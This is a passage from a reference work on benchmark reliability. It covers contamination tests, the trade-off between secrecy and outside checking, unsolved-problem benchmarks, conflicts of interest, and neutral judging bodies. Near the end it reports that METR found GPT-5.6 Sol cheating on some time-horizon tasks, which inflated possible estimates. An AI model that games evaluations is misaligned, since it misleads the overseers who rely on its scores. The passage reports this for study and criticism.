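Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, used 10,000 shuffles for each combination of model and benchmark. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, and SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, four shuffles were at least as likely as the published order:

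p = (1 + 4) / 10,001 = 0.0005

The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. With 99, the lowest possible value is 0.01. That is too high for an audit of many models, where some small values will occur by chance. Xu and colleagues ran 27 tests, so a common correction requires p to be below 0.05/27, or about 0.002. Oren and colleagues describe a version without this lower limit, which divides the benchmark into pieces and checks whether the published order is consistently more likely than the average shuffle.

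The next table compares the results Oren's team published in 2023 with those of Xu's team from June 2026 and a November 2026 check in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*.

| Date | Models and benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A small model trained on ten planted test sets | Detected all seven sets planted 10 or more times and none of the three planted once |
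| 2023 | Four public models, eight benchmarks | One borderline case (Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, p = 0.001) and mild signs for MMLU |
| June 2026 | Four image-reading models, three medical benchmarks | Two detections, one of them false |
| June 2026 | Five image-reading models, a public copy of OmniMedVQA | Detected in all five |
| November 2026 | Eight small models, 520 requests from AdvBench | No detections |

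The false detection involved PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue samples. LLaVA-OneVision assigned a higher probability to the published order, but so did BLIP-2, an older model that could hardly have trained on it. PathVQA groups its questions by the slide they came from, so neighboring questions are related. When Xu and colleagues rearranged the questions, the effect disappeared for both models. Benchmark makers can prevent this by shuffling the questions before release and saying so, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

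The OmniMedVQA result is more convincing because BLIP-2 showed no preference there.

The ordering test detects contamination only if the model has seen the whole file in its published order, usually about four times or more. It would miss a model that learned the questions from forum posts or near-copies. The auditor also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many companies don't provide.

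### What a negative result is worth

An audit may find nothing because the model is clean or because the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to estimate the difference. Many detection methods give each item a score that tends to be higher if the model saw it in training. Let e be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among the unseen ones. If an auditor checks m items and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest contaminated share that the audit has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

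2.486 / (e√m)

With 1,000 items and e = 0.5, that is 16%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that had memorized the answers to 16% of the items would score about 66%, and the audit would still have a one-in-five chance of finding nothing. The formula is only a rough guide, because it was unreliable for small samples in Shihab and colleagues' experiments. They therefore recommend simulating the actual test in advance, with items that the model is known to have seen or not seen.

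Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for detecting whether a model had trained on benchmark data. They tried them on 25 models, mostly in cases where the right verdict was known, and only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. One method falsely flagged OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, as having trained on parts of two benchmarks, probably because the comparison questions differed slightly from the benchmark questions in style or difficulty.

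Other methods ask a model to complete a question from its first part. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) notes that a model can predict a short ending even if it has never seen it. It also cites evidence that a brief stage of reinforcement learning can hide contamination from earlier training. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of training data are still the most reliable evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that even a correct finding that a test is uncontaminated can become outdated, because the next web crawl may collect the test.

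### Secrecy against checkability

The methods in this reference for making answers correct require people to see those answers. The granzyme A record lets a reviewer check the answer in minutes, but a model trained on the record can learn the answer from it. Rationales are worse than answer keys because they contain the whole derivation. Change logs can also expose test material, and one was apparently the source of GPT-5.2's information about `edit_only`. Even OpenAI's report on memorized fixes prints several of those fixes in full.

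Benchmark makers have several ways to compromise, and each reduces outside scrutiny in a different way.

| Compromise | What it costs in outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Held-out set | Outsiders can't look for wrong keys at all |
| Delayed publication | Outsiders find errors only after people have relied on the scores |
| Published hashes of sealed items | Outsiders can check that nobody changed a key, but not that it is right |
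| Controlled access with logs | The maintainers choose the critics, who may not be free to publish their evidence |
| Regular replacement | Critics have little time to check each set before the next one |

Keeping a held-out set private can delay the discovery of its errors. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and Epoch AI warned of widespread errors in them 18 months after the benchmark's announcement. Outside mathematicians could have found some of those errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems.

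Small private tests are even harder to judge. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) presents ten coding tasks based on software licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%. The code isn't on the public internet, so contamination is unlikely. But one faulty task could move a score by up to ten percentage points, and outsiders can't inspect the full set for faults.

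Held-out items may not stay secret. Testing a model through a company's online service sends the questions to that company, and a maintainer can ask the company not to store them but usually can't verify that it complied. Companies can also get access by agreement, as OpenAI has with much of FrontierMath.

Delayed publication and hashes work well together. The maintainers publish a hash of the sealed items on the first day, then publish the items with their full records when they retire the test. Anyone can then confirm that these are the original items and recalculate the old scores without any flawed items. This approach suits a test that lasts six months better than one that lasts five years. Until the test is retired, a developer who disputes a result can't examine the item behind it unless the maintainers reveal it early and replace it.

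Controlled access lets reviewers criticize a test while it is still in use. Reviewers sign an agreement not to share the items, and a log records who saw which item and when. If an item later turns up in public, maintainers can use the log to narrow down the source. Maintainers who want credible reviews should admit some people who have criticized the benchmark before, because a friendly panel may miss the same errors the original reviewers missed.

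Regularly replacing test items limits the damage from leaks but doesn't prevent them. Some coding benchmarks continually collect new issues from GitHub, so a model can be tested on issues that appeared after its training ended. *EvalSafetyGap* lists constant maintenance as the main drawback. Someone has to review every new batch, and scores from different batches are comparable only if the batches are equally hard.

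A random split can combine some of these advantages. Suppose the makers of a 500-item benchmark choose 100 items at random, publish them with their complete records and seal the other 400. If outside experts check all 100 and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the sealed items are flawed. If they find 10 flawed items, the sealed set probably has about 40, and the makers should review it again. The split also helps detect contamination, since a model that scores much higher on the public items than on the sealed ones was probably trained on them. This works only if the makers choose the public items before they review any, because otherwise they may publish their best work and seal the rest.

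### Tests with no answer to leak

An unsolved problem has no answer that could leak into training data. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 public mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom selected them for interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on a website he runs, which collects questions posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works without internet access and has $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. A separate program then checks that the proof addresses exactly the stated conjecture and adds no assumptions. It reruns the whole proof in Lean, in an environment the model can't alter.

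GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. GPT-6 Astra resolved three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of the five resolved conjectures dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns how small the whole numbers in a set can be if every selection from the set must have a different sum. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture about the limit.

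This format removes most of the conflict between secrecy and checking, because there is no answer key to hide or get wrong and anyone can run the checking program on a published proof. The remaining weak point is the translation of each conjecture into Lean, where a small mistake could make a hard problem easy. Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library of formal conjectures. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each one.

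The benchmark also has drawbacks. Four of the five models scored zero, so the scores don't rank those four. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it can express it in Lean. A solution isn't necessarily original, since an open problem may need only a small change to a known method. Each solved conjecture becomes an ordinary test item with a public answer, so Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing later models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when those models' training ended.

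Other tests of unsolved problems ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. One of these, Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, needs a separate checking program for each problem. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might not have recognized a correct solution. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

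A third project, First Proof, uses problems that mathematicians have solved in their own work but not published. This guarantees that a solution exists, and models can answer in ordinary mathematical prose. However, grading is labor-intensive. The second round took thirty referees for 39 submissions, and grading has to be repeated for every new model.

None of these formats suits most expert questions. No program can prove that a diagnosis or an interpretation of a contract is correct, so the makers of medical and legal tests still need an answer key and must decide who may see it.

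## Who has the authority to certify an answer

The answer key for a question about heart disease could come from a cardiologist's judgment, a clinical trial, a vote by a panel of specialists, or a national treatment guideline. Each is a different reason to accept the answer, and the four can lead to different answers.

| Ground of authority | Why people accept the answer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
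| Credentials | A qualified specialist gave it | Specialists make mistakes, especially outside their own field |
| Checkable evidence | Anyone can repeat the calculation or read the source | Few people have the time or skill to do so |
| Accountable procedure | Named people followed published rules, and others could appeal | Everyone involved may share a mistake |
| Legal or institutional mandate | A court, regulator or exam board has the power to decide | The power covers only certain people and purposes |

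The HLE question whose key was −√2 had passed two rounds of expert review. Basic trigonometry shows that the key is wrong, so here the evidence should override the reviewers' credentials and the review procedure.

The correct answer sometimes depends on legal authority rather than scientific evidence. In 1893, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables under the tariff law of the time. The court knew that botanists classify them as fruit, but it had the power to decide what "vegetables" meant for importers. A benchmark question about whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable therefore has to specify whether it concerns tariff law or botany.

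A mandate also has limits. The board behind the software-testing exam can decide which input device earns a candidate the mark, but that decision doesn't bind a developer who uses the same question to test what a model knows about hardware.

Credentials and procedure can conflict in ClinVar, because an expert panel may overrule a laboratory that has studied the gene for longer.

Maintainers can handle these conflicts more easily if they record the basis for each item's answer. If a court reverses a ruling, for example, they can then find every answer that depended on it.

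### Three conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest does the most damage when outsiders can't check the evidence, because they then have to trust a procedure run by people who gain from the result.

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark on which it competes with other companies. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems for which it gets only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

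Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the access. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and didn't have that permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission before its December announcement of the o3 model, which featured a record FrontierMath score. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who had the solutions, which a company could use to train its models or to choose between versions of a model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them.

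Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors and promised to disclose such agreements in advance. It said that a benchmark of this quality is expensive and that it had approached several potential funders. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Outsiders can't check a verbal agreement, so the 50 held-out solutions are the stronger safeguard. If a model does much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, it has probably benefited from OpenAI's access. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small advantage. For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone can produce a 15-point gap. OpenAI also has the statements of the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

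OpenAI's ownership also limits who can check for errors. A rival lab that doubts a FrontierMath answer key can't read it, and Epoch can't show the key to an independent mathematician without OpenAI's consent.

The second case is HLE-Verified, made by Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba, several of whom belong to the team that develops the company's Qwen models. They were deciding which answers were correct on a test that also scores Qwen, and Alibaba Cloud later reported HLE-Verified results in its announcement of Qwen3.5. Reviewers who know what Qwen answered may find that answer more convincing, even if they are trying to be fair.

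The published scores show no sign of this. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points from the revision, while the six rival models in the same table gained between 7.8 and 11.5, or 9.2 on average. On the corrected questions, Qwen3-Max gained 34.3 points and its rivals gained an average of 34.4.

This comparison covers only one Qwen model. Zhai and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3.5-Plus but left it out of their main results table. The comparison also cannot detect decisions that help all AI models, such as accepting an answer that the models share but most specialists would reject.

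Alibaba's better defense is that the revised questions are public, with notes on what changed, so a competitor can contest any edit. Alibaba itself has accepted a competitor's corrections. In TAU2-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, it tested every model on the airline tasks with fixes that Anthropic had proposed when releasing Claude Opus 4.5.

In the third case, critics questioned the timing of OpenAI's publication. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro on July 8, 2026, and released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *GPT-5.6*, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that Sol had scored 64.6% on the benchmark, compared with 80% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and suggested that this may help explain the timing. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a reposted article edited with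 AI, collects complaints that OpenAI rejected the test as soon as xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken GPT-5.5.

The Decoder had already raised this suspicion in February, when OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. It mentioned a "possible strategic angle", because a contaminated test can make rivals look better than they are.

The main reply is that the faults were real, since the five engineers found more broken tasks than OpenAI's process did. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark before either July announcement, although it was concerned about copied solutions rather than broken tasks.

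OpenAI may have chosen the date to suit itself and still have been right about the tasks.

A harder objection to answer is that developers have the most reason to audit the tests on which they do badly. In Artificial Analysis's coding index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. If developers audit only the tests on which they score poorly, the tests that remain will favor the companies that do the most auditing, even if every audit is honest.

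Without OpenAI's verdict on each task, outsiders can't tell whether removing the broken ones would help its model. If 30% of the tasks are broken, Fable 5 must have passed between 71% and 100% of the sound ones, and Sol between 49% and 92%, so either model could be ahead. A developer could avoid some of this suspicion by announcing an audit's method and publication date before testing its next model.

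Companies have even more control over their internal tests. Ganhotra gives examples from 2026 product launches. Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and Anthropic reported an internal coding test that compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor. In such cases, the company writes the tasks, decides what counts as correct, runs the test and chooses whether to publish the result.

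### When maintainers and tests disagree

People can also disagree about whether an answer is correct because they want different things from it. SWE-bench's grader accepts a fix if it passes the project's tests, but the project's maintainers also have to read the code and work with it for years.

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the difference. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR added the other 31, which had failed, to check the grader's rejections. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models released between 2024 and 2025.

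The maintainers reviewed each fix on GitHub, much as they would in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They decided whether to accept it or request changes, and gave their main reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

METR also included 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them, which shows how much their decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

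After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points lower than the automated ones (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment corrects for good fixes that maintainers reject, but not for bad ones they accept. The earlier formula for correcting human checkers' mistakes corrects for both. If the maintainers also accept a tenth of bad fixes, an observed rate of 34% becomes 41% instead of 50%, so the true gap could be larger than 24 points.

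The study also put the models at a disadvantage by giving each one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't treat the results as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the gap may differ for current models. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the automated ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were state of the art at release.

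The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes help settle whose judgment should count. Some fixes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. A maintainer can show this by running the program, so the tests that accepted these fixes were inadequate. Other fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Here the maintainers' authority is closer to a mandate, because they decide what goes into their project.

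A company that wants to know how much of a maintainer's work it can hand to an AI model should use the maintainers' standard. A researcher who only wants to know which model fixes more bugs could use better tests, which give the same result each time and cost less than paying maintainers to review every new model.

The choice of standard can change a result much more than this. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on some tasks. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, as METR's rules require, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. It also tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had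 to approve its report before publication.

### When models outperform the experts

Experts can no longer assume that they know more than the model they are testing. In FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review flagged far more errors than the human reviewers had found. AI-Radar, a technology site, reports that an independent researcher found a DeepSeek model contradicting some answer keys in GPQA and HLE, then used Python scripts to confirm that the keys were wrong.

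If human answer keys always prevailed, a benchmark would mark the best models wrong on the questions where they had surpassed the people who wrote it. Letting models overturn keys is also less risky than it sounds, because people can often check a solution they could not have found. An expert who would need a week to solve a problem may need only an hour to follow the model's derivation.

The derivation matters because agreement between models is weak evidence on its own. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and several models agree on an alternative answer for 60% of the wrong keys but only 2% of the correct ones. When the models agree against a key, it is wrong 61% of the time. If the models make more of the same mistakes and agree against 10% of the correct keys, this falls to 24%. A maintainer who replaced every such key with the models' answer would then introduce about three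 errors for each one corrected.

The risk is greatest when similar models write a test, audit it and take it. Suppose a model writes the answers for a new benchmark and gets 10% of them wrong. An auditor from an unrelated model family might miss 20% of these errors, leaving 2% of the answers wrong. A closely related auditor might miss 70% of the errors, leaving 7% of the answers wrong.

Suppose two equally capable models take a test whose answer key, written by another model, is wrong on 7% of items. Both answer 90% of the correctly keyed items correctly. One is related to the model that wrote the key and gives the same wrong answer on 70% of the miskeyed items, so it scores 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.7 = 88.6%. The other is unrelated, matches only 10% of the wrong keys, and scores 84.4%. The first model leads by about four points because its family makes the same mistakes, and another audit by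 a model from that family would probably not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro had a mild form of this circularity, because Codex-based agents audited a test that is used to score Codex. The engineers' separate review helped, but "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the flagged tasks. This may be because the filter was very accurate, or because the engineers expected to find faults. Including some unflagged tasks in their review would have helped to show which.

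Formal proof partly avoids circular validation. The program that checks a Lean proof applies fixed logical rules and isn't trained on data, so it can't share a model's misconceptions. But the translation of the problem into Lean can still be wrong. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which can't be negative. If one model overlooks such a detail and a similar model approves the translation, the validation is circular again. A person should therefore check the translated statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

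Experiments are independent of the models in a different way. A chemist who measures a melting point gets a result that doesn't depend on what the models learned. But experiments cost money and can take months, and somebody still has to decide whether the sample and the conditions match the question. If a model designs the experiment and interprets the data, some of its assumptions may carry over into the result.

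For many professional questions, no proof or experiment is available. Later evidence sometimes settles them, as when a biopsy shows which diagnosis was right. A court may settle a contract dispute by its legal authority. Until then, the best available answer key is a record of what independent specialists concluded and why.

### Who could act as a neutral judge

Several kinds of organization could take over some of these decisions from AI developers.

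| Organization | Who would pay | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Community-run testing service | Developers' fees and public grants | A rich company could fund many of the test writers |
| Professional body or data guild | Members' dues and sales to developers | Members could restrict entry or favor their largest customer |
| Standards organization | Member companies, which also pay for their experts' time | Companies with the most people on a committee could write the rules |
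| Government institute | Taxpayers | Ministers could favor national companies or change its priorities |

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a community-run service called PeerBench, modeled on supervised exams for people. Test writers, called validators, would prove their identity and deposit money. Each would write private questions and publish a hash of them, then run the registered models on the questions and save the responses. A public source of random numbers would select some questions for early release so other validators could rerun them and look for discrepancies. After about a month, everything would become public and the questions would be retired.

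Other validators would rate each set of questions, and better-rated sets would count for more in a model's final score. Validators whose reputation fell too low could lose their deposits. Only models released before the validators started writing the questions would be eligible, which would prevent training on them.

Wohnig and colleagues released a prototype with the paper but left a collusion-resistant scoring system for future work. They suggest that an existing body such as MLCommons or NIST, the US standards agency, could host the service, with a rotating exam board from several institutions. Developers would pay modest fees, and public money would help academic teams take part.

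The reputation system could discourage correct dissent. A validator's standing as a reviewer would depend on how closely their ratings matched the final ones. If nine of ten validators had learned the same outdated convention, the tenth would lose influence by rejecting questions based on it. The proposed procedure does not let that validator appeal and present evidence.

Fees are another weak point, because a testing service that depended on AI developers for income would have a reason to keep them happy. Moody's, the credit-rating agency that Wohnig and colleagues mention as an example of credible oversight, has a similar incentive, since the companies that issue bonds pay it to rate them. In 2017, Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to settle US claims over its ratings of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

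The newsletter Data Leverage argues for data guilds, which could grow out of medical societies, unions or academic associations. Guild members would supply expert data to AI developers, and the guilds would set standards, keep provenance records, bargain over pay and settle disputes about quality. According to the newsletter, developers need a steady supply of trusted answers in fields such as medicine and law, which gives organized experts bargaining power that individual contractors lack.

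Guilds are still mostly a proposal, although professional groups already do parts of this work. ClinGen's expert panels classify genetic variants, and medical specialty boards write and score exams for doctors. *Data Leverage* acknowledges that guilds could become cartels or set their entry requirements too high. A guild would also have a conflict of interest if it sold training data to a developer and certified the tests used to score that developer's models.

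Standards organizations have so far concentrated on procedures. In 2024, the international bodies ISO and IEC began publishing a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. Organizations can use these standards to manage and measure their data, but the standards don't determine whether a particular answer is correct. MLCommons goes further by running its own safety benchmark and building the system of contributor records described earlier. Its members include companies that develop AI models, so its independence depends on keeping those companies out of decisions about their own scores.

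Government institutes don't need developers' fees, and they can offer secure facilities for private tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has published open-source software for running evaluations, and a center within NIST tests models. Neither routinely certifies the answer keys of other organizations' benchmarks.

Governments have their own interests in the results. In September 2025, the NIST center reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones, and the US commerce secretary presented the findings as proof of American dominance. The findings may well be right, but a Chinese developer has as much reason to want them independently checked as Alibaba's competitors have to want a check of HLE-Verified. Sharing the cost among several funders can reduce the influence of any single government. UniProt does this with funding from the United States, Switzerland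 and a European research organization.
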